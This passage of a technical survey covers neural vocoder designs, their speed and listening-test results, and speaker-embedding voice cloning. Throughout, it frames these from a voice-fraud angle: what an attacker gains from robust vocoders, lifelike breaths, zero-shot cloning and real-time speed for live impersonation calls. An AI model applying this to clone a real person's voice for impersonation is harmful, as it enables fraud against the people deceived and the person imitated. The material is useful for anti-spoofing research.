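It is less clear how much the mixture improves the sound. In 2017 van den Oord and colleagues combined it with the higher sampling rate, and WaveNet's MOS rose from 4.21 to 4.41. They attributed the gain to audio fidelity, but the training data had also grown from 25 to 65 hours. In *ClariNet*, Ping, Peng and Chen (2018) compared output distributions directly. A single normal curve scored 4.40, a mixture of normal curves 4.38, a softmax with 2,048 levels 4.31 and the mixture of logistics 4.03. They found the mixture of logistics prone to numerical problems in training, so its low score may reflect how hard it is to train well.

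Smooth distributions of any kind work poorly for silence. Samples in a silent passage barely vary, so training pushes the predicted width towards zero. Tsiaras found that a network predicting a smooth distribution sometimes output centres and widths far outside the normal range, which spoiled parts of the speech, while the softmax version rarely did this. The usual precaution is to set a minimum width, as Ping and colleagues did by keeping its natural logarithm at or above −9.

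### Training in parallel and generating in sequence

During training, the whole recording is available, so the network can predict every sample at the same time, each from the real samples before it. In 2017 van den Oord and colleagues trained on clips of 7,680 samples, about a third of a second each, and computed all the predictions for a clip in a single pass through the network.

During generation, WaveNet has to produce samples one at a time, because it can't compute sample 5,000 until it has produced sample 4,999. One second of audio at 24,000 samples a second therefore takes 24,000 sequential passes through the network.

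Tsiaras gives a small example of the loop with four levels, numbered 0 to 3, and a receptive field of three samples. From x₁, x₂ and x₃, the network computes probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1 for the four levels. A random draw picks level 1, although level 2 was more likely. The network then computes the next set of probabilities from x₂, x₃ and the new sample. Because of the random draws, two runs on the same spectrogram give two different waveforms.

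Always choosing the most likely value removes sounds that are random by nature. In 2017 van den Oord and colleagues gave the example of white noise, where each sample is most likely to be near zero whatever came before. The single most likely waveform is therefore complete silence, while a typical one is a steady hiss. When they had a network generate the most likely speech they could find, that speech was almost silent too.

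A naive program also repeats a lot of work on each pass. With filter length 2 and one cycle of ten layers, a single output depends on 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 512 = 1,023 intermediate results, and the program has already computed nearly all of them for earlier samples. In *Fast Wavenet Generation Algorithm*, Paine, Khorrami and colleagues (2016) store these results in queues, one per layer, each as long as that layer's dilation. Each new sample then needs only ten new results.

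Even with stored results, WaveNet must generate samples one at a time. The 2017 version, using this method, generated 172 samples a second on a graphics processor of the time, so one second of speech took about 2 minutes and 20 seconds. *WaveNet launches in the Google Assistant* (van den Oord and Walters, 2017) describes the original model as a research prototype that needed too much computing for consumer products. Later vocoders avoided this problem by generating many samples at once.

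### The 2016 listening tests

Van den Oord and colleagues first tested WaveNet as a complete synthesiser, without a mel spectrogram. For local conditioning, they used a pitch curve from a separate model and linguistic features for every 5 milliseconds of speech, such as the current speech sound, the syllable's stress and the position in the phrase. They compared WaveNet with two older Google systems, a concatenative one that joins snippets of recorded speech and a parametric one that predicts the settings of a conventional vocoder. All three used the same recordings, 24.6 hours of a professional speaker for US English and 34.8 hours of another for Mandarin.

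Paid native speakers rated 100 new sentences without being told which system had produced them. The researchers threw out about 40% of the ratings because the listeners had not worn headphones.

| Speech | US English MOS | Mandarin MOS |
|---|---|---|
| Parametric system | 3.67 | 3.79 |
| Concatenative system | 3.86 | 3.47 |
| WaveNet | 4.21 | 4.08 |
| Real recordings, 256 mu-law levels | 4.46 | 4.25 |
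| Real recordings, 16 bits | 4.55 | 4.21 |

In US English, the best older system, which was concatenative, had a mean opinion score 0.69 below that of real speech, while WaveNet's was 0.34 below. Listeners comparing the two systems side by side preferred WaveNet 49% of the time and the concatenative system 20%, and had no preference in the other 31%.

Without the pitch curve as input, WaveNet's lead over the concatenative system in listener preference shrank to 41% against 32%, and it sometimes stressed the wrong words. The researchers suggested that its receptive field of 240 milliseconds was too short to capture how pitch rises and falls over a sentence.

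### Tacotron 2 against real recordings

Tacotron 2 gives WaveNet a mel spectrogram instead of linguistic features and a pitch curve. Its mean opinion score (MOS) of 4.526 was close to the 4.582 of real recordings, though raters slightly preferred the recordings in side-by-side comparisons. A WaveNet with similar improvements but the older, hand-designed linguistic inputs scored lower, at 4.341 ± 0.051.

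Shen and colleagues note that the test sentences shared some phrases and common words with the training data, which may have raised the scores. On a different set of 100 sentences, the system scored 4.354. Six of those sentences had mispronunciations, and 23 had unnatural rhythm, stress or pitch. These errors come mostly from the network that predicts the spectrogram, since the vocoder only turns that spectrogram into sound. On 37 news headlines, the system scored 4.148, almost the same as the 4.137 for the WaveNet with linguistic inputs.

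The near-tie with real speech also comes from a single laboratory that used a voice with many hours of clean recordings. In *WaveGlow* (2018), which introduced a competing vocoder, a WaveNet scored 3.885 and real recordings scored 4.274, a gap seven times as large. *MUSHRA-1S* (2025) warns that what people rate as "excellent" shifts as they hear newer systems, so a 4.5 from 2017 may not mean the same today.

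### Predicted and real spectrograms

A vocoder can learn from predicted or from real spectrograms, and can then receive either kind. Shen and colleagues tested all four combinations:

| WaveNet trained on | Given predicted spectrograms | Given real spectrograms |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted spectrograms | 4.526 ± 0.066 | 4.449 ± 0.060 |
| Real spectrograms | 4.362 ± 0.066 | 4.522 ± 0.055 |

Quality is best when a vocoder is trained on the same kind of spectrogram it receives in use. A vocoder trained on real spectrograms scores 0.16 lower when it receives the smoother predicted ones. One trained on predicted spectrograms scores 0.08 lower when it receives real ones, slightly more than either score's margin of error. An attacker who connects a vocoder trained on real speech to a separate text-to-spectrogram network faces the larger drop.

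Predicted spectrograms must line up exactly with the recording to be used for training. If the first network predicted each frame from its own previous output, its speech might be faster or slower than the real speaker's. Shen and colleagues therefore gave it the real previous frame at every step, which kept each predicted frame in time with the audio.

The network that predicts spectrograms also ends in five convolutional layers that correct each frame using the frames before and after it. Removing these layers lowered the score to 4.429, even though WaveNet has many convolutions of its own.

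### How much past audio the vocoder needs

Shen and colleagues also shrank the vocoder, changing the number of layers and the dilation cycles:

| Layers | Dilations in each cycle | Receptive field | MOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 to 512 | 6,139 samples (255.8 ms) | 4.526 |
| 24 | 1 to 32 | 505 samples (21.0 ms) | 4.547 |
| 12 | 1 to 32 | 253 samples (10.5 ms) | 4.481 |
| 30 | 1 only | 61 samples (2.5 ms) | 3.930 |

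The four receptive fields all fit the formula with filter length 3. Cutting the field from 256 milliseconds to 10.5 lowered the score by only 0.045, which is within the margin of error. Shen and colleagues propose that this is because the mel spectrogram already carries the slow patterns of speech, such as which sound comes next and how the pitch moves, and is much closer to the waveform than linguistic features are. WaveNet only has to generate the fine detail between frames, and 10.5 milliseconds is less than the 12.5 from one frame to the next.

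They did not run the same test with linguistic features, so the explanation remains a hypothesis, though the 2016 model's stress errors are consistent with it.

Without dilation, the score falls to 3.93 even though the network has 30 layers, so depth cannot replace context. Hua estimates that finding the pitch takes two voice periods, about 10 milliseconds for a typical woman, which may explain where the limit lies. Tacotron 2's speaker was a woman, so a context of 10.5 milliseconds would just cover two periods, while the undilated network's 2.5 milliseconds would cover only about half of one.

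Other work suggests that short receptive fields aren't always enough. *Quasi-Periodic WaveNet* (2020), which stretches the dilations to suit the voice's pitch, concluded that the performance of autoregressive models depends strongly on receptive field length. One network in the 2019 version of that work had a receptive field of 61 samples, the same as Tacotron 2's worst vocoder, so the two findings agree for short receptive fields.

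A WaveNet may need more layers to model several voices than to model one. In *Multi-Speaker End-to-End Speech Synthesis* (2019), a system trained on many speakers generally sounded better as its WaveNet grew from 20 layers to 30 and 40. That WaveNet was conditioned on another network's hidden states instead of a mel spectrogram, so this is only indirect evidence that 12 layers may be too few for a vocoder that has to handle any target's voice.

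### Many speakers in one network

In a separate experiment, van den Oord and colleagues trained one WaveNet on 44 hours of speech from 109 people. They gave it no text and conditioned it globally on a list of 109 numbers, with a 1 in the speaker's position and 0 everywhere else. The model could generate speech in any of the 109 voices. The list has no position for anyone outside the training set, so it can't by itself be used to produce a new person's voice.

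Without text, the network produced smooth speech with realistic intonation that mixed real words with invented ones. Its receptive field was about 300 milliseconds, long enough for only the last two or three speech sounds, so it could not form sentences. Training on all the speakers gave better predictions than training on one, which suggests that much of what the network learned applied to every voice.

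Van den Oord and colleagues noticed that, besides the voices, the network reproduced the speakers' breathing and mouth movements, the acoustics of the room and the quality of the recording. Breaths and lip sounds make a fake more lifelike. The room acoustics and recording quality may help or hurt an attacker, depending on the source recordings. A network trained on a noisy video of the target speaking is likely to reproduce the noise, which could sound out of place on a call supposedly from a quiet office.

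## Faster neural vocoders after WaveNet

The first WaveNet vocoders sounded good but took minutes to generate a second of speech, too slow for a phone call or a voice assistant. Between 2017 and 2023, researchers developed faster vocoders. Some kept the sample-by-sample loop and reduced the computation in each step, but most replaced it with a network that outputs a whole stretch of audio in one or a few passes.

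### Why WaveNet was slow

Kalchbrenner, Elsen and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Audio Synthesis*, broke the generation time down as

T = n × Σ (cᵢ + dᵢ)

Here n is the number of samples, cᵢ is the arithmetic time of operation i, and dᵢ is the time the processor needs to launch that operation. Each of WaveNet's 30 layers needs two large matrix multiplications, which makes 60 operations per sample. On an Nvidia P100 graphics processor, each launch took 5 microseconds regardless of how much arithmetic followed. The 60 launches therefore take 300 microseconds, which limits WaveNet to about 3,300 samples a second even if the arithmetic takes no time.

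Their ordinary implementation generated 170 samples a second. Rewriting the whole loop as a single operation on the processor raised this to 8,000, so the software caused much of the slowness. That was still only a third of the 24,000 samples a second needed for real time. Van den Oord and colleagues mention an earlier WaveNet that ran in real time, but it was a much smaller network and sounded far worse.

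Kalchbrenner and colleagues' own vocoder, WaveRNN, still generates samples in order but needs only five operations for each. It is a recurrent network that updates a summary of the past (896 numbers in the main version) at every sample, so it doesn't need a deep stack of layers to look back. It also splits each 16-bit sample into two 8-bit halves, which takes 512 outputs instead of 65,536. For level 40,000, which is 156 × 256 + 64, the network first draws 156 and then uses that result to draw 64.

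WaveRNN generated 96,000 samples a second on the P100, four times real time. It scored 4.37 against WaveNet's 4.51, although 800 side-by-side ratings showed no significant difference between the two. A version with about 95% of its weights set to zero scored 4.33. Kalchbrenner and colleagues estimated that this version would produce up to 31,400 samples a second on a Snapdragon 835 phone processor, which is faster than real time, and up to 21,600 on the older Snapdragon 808, which is slightly slower. They based these estimates on timings of the main operations and did not run the complete vocoder on a phone.

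### Parallel WaveNet's teacher and student

Parallel WaveNet, which van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2017, starts from random noise with one value per audio sample. It computes each output sample as

xₜ = zₜ × sₜ + μₜ

where zₜ is the noise value at that position, and the network calculates the scale sₜ and the shift μₜ from the earlier noise values only. Take the noise 0.5, −1, 2 and a toy network that always sets the scale to 0.5 and the shift to 0.8 times the previous noise value. The outputs are 0.25, −0.1 and 0.2. The third output needs the second noise value but not the second output, so the computer can work out all three at once.

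Training such a network directly is slow. To find the probability of a real recording, the network has to recover the noise that would produce it, and it needs each noise value before it can find the next. WaveNet has the opposite problem, since it evaluates recordings quickly and generates slowly. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore used a trained WaveNet as a teacher. The parallel network, the student, generates audio, and the teacher computes in a single pass how probable that audio is. Training minimises

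D(student, teacher) = H(student, teacher) − H(student)

The first term is large when the teacher assigns low probability to the student's audio. The second term measures how varied the student's output is. Without it, the student would learn to produce the teacher's single most likely waveform, which is close to silence.

This measure alone did not produce natural speech, partly because quiet audio satisfies it. The researchers added a penalty for wrong average power in each frequency band, which stops the student from producing whispered speech, and a penalty based on a classifier of speech sounds, which discourages bad pronunciation. With the power penalty, listeners comparing the student with Google's older concatenative system preferred the student 60% of the time and the older system 15% of the time. Adding the pronunciation penalty changed this to 66% and 10%.

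Parallel WaveNet's student network generated over 500,000 samples a second on a P100 GPU, against 172 for its WaveNet teacher, and both had a mean opinion score of 4.41. Google used the student in Google Assistant. The training procedure is complicated and requires a fully trained WaveNet.

### WaveGlow and reversible networks

*WaveGlow* needs no teacher because every step of its network is reversible. The network learns to turn real speech into noise during training, then runs backwards to turn noise into speech.

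Each step splits its values into two halves, a and b. A WaveNet-style network takes a and the mel spectrogram and outputs a scale s and a shift t, and the step replaces b with s × b + t. If s is 2, t is 1 and b is 4, the new value is 9. Because a passes through unchanged, the reverse step can recompute the same s and t and recover b as (9 − 1) / 2 = 4. The WaveNet-style network never has to run backwards, so it can be arbitrarily complicated. Between steps, the model mixes the values with a matrix W so that the same half isn't left unchanged every time.

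The probability of a recording x then follows from the noise z it turns into:

log p(x) = log p(z) + Σ log|s| + Σ log|det W|

The last two sums correct for how much the steps stretch the values. Training raises this one number, without a second network or extra penalties.

WaveGlow has 12 such steps with eight layers each, or 96 layers in all. On an Nvidia V100, it generated about 520,000 samples a second for a ten-second clip, which is 24 times real time at its 22,050 Hz sampling rate. It generated fewer samples per second on shorter clips. Its mean opinion score was 3.96, against 3.89 for an open-source WaveNet and 3.82 for Griffin-Lim, each with a margin of about 0.13, so the three are barely distinguishable. Griffin-Lim scored far closer to WaveNet here than in Google's test, possibly because the open-source WaveNet was weaker than Google's own.

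### Adversarial training and Parallel WaveGAN

A generative adversarial network consists of two networks trained against each other. The discriminator learns to distinguish generated audio from real recordings, and the generator learns to produce audio that the discriminator classifies as real. Only the generator is needed after training.

Yamamoto, Song and Kim (2019), in *Parallel WaveGAN*, used a 30-layer WaveNet as the generator. They removed the causal restriction, so each layer can use later positions as well as earlier ones, and fed in noise instead of past samples. As well as using a discriminator, they compared spectrograms of the generated and real audio at frame lengths of 10, 25 and 50 milliseconds, since shorter frames give more precise timing but less precise frequency. The vocoder scored 1.36 with the 25-millisecond comparison alone and 4.06 with all three. They argue that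 a generator trained on only one kind of spectrogram can match it closely and still produce a poor waveform.

Parallel WaveGAN generated speech 28.7 times faster than real time on a V100 GPU. It trained in 2.8 days on two V100s, compared with 12.7 days for ClariNet, a teacher-student vocoder, including the time to train its teacher. ClariNet sounded better when given spectrograms of recorded speech, scoring 4.21. In a text-to-speech system, where the spectrograms contain prediction errors, Parallel WaveGAN scored 4.16 and ClariNet 4.00. Adding a discriminator to ClariNet raised its score to 4.14, which suggests that adversarial training makes a vocoder more tolerant of such errors.

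### The HiFi-GAN generator

*HiFi-GAN* (Kong, Kim and Bae, 2020) dropped the WaveNet generator. Its generator takes 80 mel bands per frame, with 256 audio samples between frames, and upsamples the frames to the audio rate inside the network. The largest version, V1, has four upsampling blocks with strides of 8, 8, 2 and 2, so one frame becomes 8 values per channel, then 64, 128 and 256. Its transposed convolutions have filter lengths of 16, 16, 4 and 4, each a multiple of its stride. This avoids partial overlap, though the trained weights can still add tonal artifacts.

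After each transposed convolution, three sets of ordinary convolutions with filter lengths of 3, 7 and 11 run in parallel, and the network adds their outputs. Each set has six layers with dilations of 1, 1, 3, 1, 5 and 1. By the receptive field formula for WaveNet, the three sets cover 25, 73 and 121 values. In the first block, where the signal has 689 values a second, 121 values span 176 milliseconds, long enough for a whole speech sound. In the last block, they span 5.5 milliseconds, about one vibration of a typical woman's vocal cords. The same design therefore handles slow patterns in the early blocks and fast ones in the later blocks.

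The generator receives no noise. Unlike WaveNet, it always produces the same waveform from the same spectrogram.

### HiFi-GAN's discriminators

HiFi-GAN trains its generator against two groups of discriminators. One, the multi-period discriminator, looks for errors in repeating patterns, which matter because voiced speech is made of regular vibrations. It has five parts with periods of 2, 3, 5, 7 and 11 samples. The part with period 3 arranges the audio in rows of three:

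| Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|
| sample 1 | sample 2 | sample 3 |
| sample 4 | sample 5 | sample 6 |
| sample 7 | sample 8 | sample 9 |

In HiFi-GAN's multi-period discriminator, the part with a period of three arranges the audio in rows of three samples. Its filters run only down the columns, so it compares samples 1, 4 and 7 with one another and never with sample 2. A tone that repeats every three samples has the same value down each column, so any irregularity stands out. Kong and colleagues chose prime periods so that the discriminator's parts would overlap as little as possible.

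The multi-scale discriminator, which comes from an earlier vocoder called MelGAN, examines consecutive samples. One part processes the raw audio, and the other two process versions averaged over two and four samples. Averaging hides fast errors, since an oscillation such as 1, −1, 1, −1 becomes 0, 0 when averaged in pairs.

Kong and colleagues tested multi-period and multi-scale discriminators on 40,000 artificial tones, with a small share of the frequencies labelled as false. When that share was 0.1%, the multi-period discriminator classified new tones correctly 85% of the time. The multi-scale discriminator was correct 50% of the time, no better than guessing.

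### The three losses

A loss is the number that training tries to reduce. The generator's total is

L = L_adv + 2 L_FM + 45 L_mel

The generator's adversarial loss, L_adv, is (D(fake) − 1)², where D is the discriminator's score. The discriminator is trained to minimize (D(real) − 1)² + D(fake)². If it scores a real clip 0.9 and a generated one 0.3, its loss is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10 and the generator's is 0.49. The generator can lower its loss only by making audio that scores closer to 1.

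The mel-spectrogram loss, L_mel, is the average absolute difference between the mel spectrograms of the generated and real audio. It keeps the speech faithful to the input and stabilizes early training. Because the loss is the same for all waveforms that share a mel spectrogram, the generator has to learn realistic fine detail from the discriminators.

The feature matching loss, L_FM, compares each discriminator layer's output for the real clip with its output for the generated one. This gives the generator more information than a single score does. The three losses have different scales, so the weights of 2 and 45 do not indicate their relative importance.

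Kong and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using V3, a smaller generator with fewer layers:

| Version | MOS |
|---|---|
| Complete V3 | 4.10 |
| Without parallel sets of convolutions | 3.92 |
| With periods of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 | 3.90 |
| Without the multi-scale discriminator | 3.74 |
| Without the mel-spectrogram loss | 3.25 |
| Without the multi-period discriminator | 2.28 |

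The multi-period discriminator matters most by a wide margin. Adding it to MelGAN raised that vocoder's score too, from 2.88 to 3.35.

### HiFi-GAN's quality and speed

In the main listening test, HiFi-GAN V1 scored 4.36, compared with 4.45 for real recordings and 4.02 for an open-source WaveNet. V1 ran 168 times faster than real time on a V100 GPU. V3 scored 4.05, about the same as the WaveNet, and ran 13 times faster than real time on a laptop CPU, where WaveGlow ran at only a fifth of real-time speed.

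HiFi-GAN also worked well on speakers absent from its training data. For nine such speakers, V1 scored 3.77, compared with 3.79 for their real recordings. An attacker who can obtain a good spectrogram of the target's voice may therefore not need to train the vocoder on that voice.

The mismatch between real and predicted spectrograms affects HiFi-GAN as it does WaveNet. With spectrograms from Tacotron 2, V1 scored 3.91. After further training on predicted spectrograms, it scored 4.18, close to the 4.23 of real speech.

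Lee, Ping and colleagues (2022), in *BigVGAN*, set out to make a HiFi-GAN-style vocoder work for any voice and recording condition. They replaced the functions between its layers with one called Snake:

f(x) = x + sin²(αx)/α

The Snake function keeps oscillating as its input x grows, which builds repeating patterns into the network. Training sets the frequency of the oscillation, α, separately for each channel. Snake can also create frequencies too high for the sampling rate, which then appear as false tones at lower frequencies. Lee and colleagues therefore doubled the rate before applying Snake, then filtered out the excess frequencies and halved the rate again. They also enlarged the network from 14 million to 112 million weights.

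BigVGAN's ordinary MOS was 4.11, barely above HiFi-GAN's 4.08. The gap was larger on noisy recordings when listeners rated how closely each clip matched its original. For Korean speech recorded on a smartphone in ordinary rooms, BigVGAN scored 4.38 and HiFi-GAN 4.21. For clean studio speech in unfamiliar languages, they scored 4.41 and 4.39. Fraudsters often have only noisy recordings of a target, so this robustness could be useful to them.

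### Diffusion vocoders

A diffusion vocoder learns to remove noise and then generates speech by starting from pure noise. During training, it mixes a real waveform x₀ with random noise ε:

x = √ā × x₀ + √(1 − ā) × ε

The number ā sets how much speech remains in the noisy waveform. If ā is 0.64, a sample of 0.5 with a noise value of −1 becomes 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.2. The network predicts the noise value, ε, from the noisy waveform and the spectrogram. If it correctly predicts −1, the original sample is (−0.2 + 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. To generate speech, the vocoder repeats this prediction in small steps, each removing a little of the noise.

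*DiffWave* (Kong, Ping and colleagues, 2020) used a WaveNet-like network of 30 layers that draws on both earlier and later audio. It was trained with up to 200 noise steps but needed only about six to generate speech, because denoising is most effective in the last steps, when little noise remains. DiffWave scored 4.44 against 4.43 for a strong WaveNet, and a small version that scored 4.37 ran more than five times faster than real time on a V100 GPU. *WaveGrad* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) also produced high-quality speech in as few as six steps. Six passes take far less time than the 24,000 WaveNet needs for one second of 24 kHz audio, but more than the single pass of an adversarial vocoder of similar size.

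### Vocos and the inverse Fourier transform

All of these vocoders do at least part of their work at the full audio rate. *Vocos* (Siuzdak, 2023) avoids this by using a network to predict the magnitude and phase of every frequency in each frame, then producing the samples with an inverse Fourier transform. Griffin-Lim also ends each iteration with this transform, but Vocos predicts the phases in a single pass instead of estimating them iteratively.

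For each frequency the network outputs two numbers, m and p, and Vocos builds the coefficient

S = eᵐ (cos p + j sin p)

where j is the square root of −1. The exponential keeps the magnitude positive. The cosine and sine deal with the circular nature of phase: 7 radians and 0.72 radians are the same angle and give the same coefficient, so the network has no artificial jump to learn. When Siuzdak had the network predict the angle directly, an automatic estimate of the MOS fell from 3.73 to 3.59.

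For speech at 24,000 samples a second, with 256 samples between frames, each layer of Vocos processes only 94 positions per second of speech, while the last layers of HiFi-GAN process 24,000. Vocos ran at about 6,700 times real-time speed on an Nvidia A100. On a server CPU it ran at 170 times real-time speed, compared with 5.8 times for HiFi-GAN and 0.4 times for BigVGAN. Listeners rated Vocos and BigVGAN about equally, at 3.62 and 3.64.

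### Comparing the families

Each row comes from the paper that introduced the vocoder, except WaveNet's, which comes from the Parallel WaveNet paper. The last column gives a reference score from the same listening test.

| Vocoder | Speed (× real time) | Hardware, year | MOS | Reference score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaveNet | 0.007 | P100, 2017 | 4.41 | concatenative system, 4.19 |
| Parallel WaveNet | over 20 | P100, 2017 | 4.41 | WaveNet, 4.41 |
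| WaveRNN | 4 | P100, 2018 | 4.37 | WaveNet, 4.51 |
| WaveGlow | 24 | V100, 2018 | 3.96 | real speech, 4.27 |
| Parallel WaveGAN | 29 | V100, 2019 | 4.06 | real speech, 4.46 |
| HiFi-GAN V1 | 168 | V100, 2020 | 4.36 | real speech, 4.45 |
| DiffWave, small | over 5 | V100, 2020 | 4.37 | WaveNet, 4.43 |
| BigVGAN | 45 | RTX 8000, 2022 | 4.11 | real speech, 4.40 |
| Vocos | 6,697 | A100, 2023 | 3.62 | real speech, 3.81 |

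The speeds are only roughly comparable. HiFi-GAN V1 ran at 168 times real time in its own paper, 94 times in Lee and colleagues' tests, and 496 times in Siuzdak's, which used a newer processor and generated 16 clips at once. A twofold or threefold difference between rows may therefore mean little, but the gap between WaveNet and the other vocoders is too large to be explained by hardware.

### WaveNet layers inside VITS

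Most of these designs dropped WaveNet's sample-by-sample loop but kept its dilated layers. WaveGlow, Parallel WaveGAN and DiffWave rely mainly on gated stacks of these layers. VITS, a single-network text-to-speech system introduced in *Conditional Variational Autoencoder with Adversarial Learning for End-to-End Text-to-Speech* (Kim, Kong and Son, 2021), also uses them.

VITS passes a learned sequence of numbers from its text side to its audio side, instead of the mel spectrogram that Tacotron 2 uses. In training, a stack of WaveNet layers converts a real recording's spectrogram into this sequence, and a HiFi-GAN V1 generator turns the sequence back into sound. A reversible network, similar in principle to WaveGlow's and also containing WaveNet layers, links the sequence to the text. To synthesize speech, VITS discards the stack that reads the spectrogram, runs the reversible network backwards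 from the text and passes the result to the HiFi-GAN generator.

The multi-speaker version of VITS feeds the speaker's identity into its WaveNet layers through global conditioning, as the 2016 WaveNet did. Because all its parts train together, VITS avoids the mismatch between real and predicted spectrograms that forces other systems to retrain their vocoders.

### Codec decoders as vocoders

Some newer systems generate speech as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model generates text. The tokens come from a neural codec, a pair of neural networks that compress and rebuild audio. Meta's EnCodec compresses 24,000 Hz audio to as little as 1.5 kilobits a second. At 6 kilobits a second, the compressed audio takes up 1/64 of the space of the 16-bit original.

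EnCodec does this by rounding in stages. If the encoder outputs 7.3 and the first table offers 0, 5 and 10, the codec stores the entry number for 5 and passes on the remainder, 2.3. It then stores the entry number for 2 from a second table with finer steps, which leaves 0.3 for the next table. Real codecs round whole lists of numbers at a time. Using more tables gives better sound at a higher bit rate. The stored entry numbers are the tokens.

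The open-source system Bark uses a language model to predict EnCodec tokens from text. EnCodec's decoder then turns the tokens into a waveform, as a vocoder does with a different input, and it can likewise be replaced without changing the rest of the system. Siuzdak trained Vocos on EnCodec tokens and had listeners rate speech rebuilt at 6 kilobits per second. Vocos scored 3.84, compared with 2.41 for EnCodec's own decoder and 4.09 for the original recordings. He offers this version of Vocos as a direct replacement for the decoder in Bark.

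### Vocoders in recent spoofing systems

The attacks in the ASVspoof 5 dataset show what people were using to make fake speech in 2024. Wang and colleagues list 32 of them, including VITS, the voice-cloning system XTTS, and the text-to-speech system ToucanTTS, paired once with HiFi-GAN and once with BigVGAN. No entry lists WaveNet as its vocoder, but some attacks may still have used it, because many entries, including one for Tacotron 2, do not specify a vocoder.

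There is now little reason to choose plain WaveNet, since HiFi-GAN V3 matched the quality of an open-source version and ran hundreds of thousands of times faster on the same processor. Researchers are still developing mel-spectrogram vocoders, including EffVOC and the range-null design of Li and colleagues, both from 2026, so codec tokens have not entirely replaced them.

### Speed and live impersonation

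When an attacker prepares a fake in advance, a faster vocoder mostly saves time and money, since a patient attacker could also use a slow one. A 30-second voice message takes about 70 minutes to generate with WaveNet at its 2017 speed and about a fifth of a second with HiFi-GAN V1 on a V100 GPU.

On a live call, the vocoder has to keep up with the conversation. The 2017 WaveNet needs 14 seconds to produce a tenth of a second of speech. HiFi-GAN V3 needs about 7 milliseconds on a laptop, based on its measured average speed, so the vocoder is no longer an obstacle, even without special hardware.

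Some delay remains, however fast the processor is, because most of these vocoders use future as well as past input. The widest filters in the first block of HiFi-GAN V1 extend almost 90 milliseconds into the future, so a live system has to wait for that much speech or use a vocoder designed to look ahead less. The stages before the vocoder add more delay. A voice conversion system needs some of the attacker's speech before it can convert it, and a text-to-speech system has to wait for a person or language model to write the reply. The speeds in the table don't include these delays. They show that vocoder speed no longer limits live impersonation, but not how natural the timing of such a call would be.

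## Giving synthetic speech a particular person's voice

The vocoder has little effect on whose voice is heard, because the mel spectrogram already carries most of that information. The harmonics of a deep voice are closer together than those of a high one. Vowels produce peaks, called formants, whose positions depend on the size and shape of the speaker's mouth and throat. A slow talker takes more frames per word. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) had one Google system read the same sentence in three voices. In one vowel, the second formant was in band 35 for the man and nearer band 40 for one of the women. If the bands cover the same range as Tacotron 2's, these correspond to roughly 1,500 Hz and 1,900 Hz.

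### General and speaker-specific vocoders

If a vocoder only renders its input, training it on other people should let it reproduce a new speaker's voice nearly as well as training it on that speaker. Early researchers did not assume this. In *Speaker-Dependent WaveNet Vocoder*, Tamamori, Hayashi and colleagues (2017) trained a separate WaveNet for each speaker.

In *Online Speaker Adaptation for WaveNet-based Neural Vocoders*, Huang, Ai and Ling (2020) trained a general WaveNet vocoder on 99 speakers. For each of ten other speakers, they then fine-tuned a separate copy on up to about 300 of that person's sentences. Listeners heard both vocoders' versions of the ten voices next to the real recordings. When asked which sounded more like the speaker, they chose the fine-tuned vocoder 38% of the time and the general one 15%, and had no preference in the other 47%. The gap was wider for naturalness,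 where they preferred the fine-tuned vocoder 54% to 22%.

The general vocoder kept most of the speaker's identity but lost some detail, much of it in pitch. Fine-tuning cut the average pitch error from 70 to 46 cents (hundredths of a semitone), while the error in the shape of the spectrum barely changed. This is slightly surprising because the input, a set of conventional vocoder measurements, included the pitch explicitly. The result may not carry over exactly to vocoders that use mel spectrograms, where the network has to infer the pitch.

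The three researchers also gave the general vocoder a speaker embedding. Listeners then found it more natural, by 41% to 26%, but any difference in similarity to the speaker could have been due to chance. *Speaker Conditional WaveRNN* (2020) reports that the same addition raised the mean opinion score by up to 95% for new speakers in new recording conditions. For an increase that large on a five-point scale, the original score must have been below 2.6, so the vocoder used for comparison had more or less failed.

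How well a vocoder reproduces an unfamiliar voice seems to depend largely on the amount and variety of its training data. *Towards Robust Neural Vocoding for Speech Generation* (2019) found that every vocoder it tested did worse on speakers who weren't in the training data. The gap was large after training on a single voice and smaller after training on a large dataset. In *Speaker independence of neural vocoders* (2019), a WaveNet trained on 56 people did about as well on six new speakers as on one from its training data. *Universal Neural Vocoding with Parallel WaveNet* (2021) reported that one vocoder for all voices beat speaker-specific ones overall, plausibly because few individuals have enough recordings to train a good vocoder alone.

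WaveNet mostly gets the speaker's identity from the spectrogram it takes as input. In one clear exception, *A Speaker-Dependent WaveNet for Voice Conversion with Non-Parallel Data*, Tian, Chng and Li (2019) replaced the spectrogram with a phonetic posteriorgram, which lists the probability of each speech sound in each frame. A posteriorgram describes what someone is saying and, ideally, nothing about who is saying it, so the voice has to come from the weights of the WaveNet, which the researchers trained on the target speaker. WaveNet can therefore store an identity when its input lacks one.

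### Google's three-part system

Jia and colleagues built their system on this division of labour. It has three networks, which they trained separately:

1. A speaker encoder turns a clip of the target into a speaker embedding of 256 numbers. They trained it for speaker verification on 36 million voice-search recordings from 18,000 US English speakers. Training rewards embeddings that point the same way for two clips of one person and different ways for two people. In use, the encoder cuts the clip into 0.8-second pieces that overlap by half and averages the results.
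2. A synthesiser, adapted from Tacotron 2, predicts a mel spectrogram from text. It receives the embedding alongside the encoded text at every step. During training, the embedding comes from the very recording that the synthesiser is learning to reproduce.
3. A 30-layer WaveNet vocoder, trained on many speakers, turns the spectrogram into sound. It never receives the embedding.

When the speaker encoder is trained separately from the synthesiser, only the synthesiser needs clean speech with transcripts, because the encoder can learn from noisy speech without them. The system can then clone a new person's voice from a few seconds of audio, with no transcript or further training. Researchers call this zero-shot cloning.

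Jia and colleagues trained one synthesiser and vocoder on VCTK, 44 hours of clean speech from 109 mostly British speakers, and another pair on LibriSpeech, 436 hours of audiobooks read by 1,172 people. For speakers absent from the training data, naturalness averaged 4.20 on VCTK and 4.12 on LibriSpeech, against 4.49 and 4.42 for real recordings. Raters separately scored how alike two speakers sounded:

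| Pair of clips | VCTK | LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| One person, two real recordings | 4.67 | 4.33 |
| Two people of the same sex, both real | 2.25 | 1.83 |
| Clone and real person, speaker in the training data | 4.22 | 3.28 |
| Clone and real person, new speaker | 3.28 | 3.03 |

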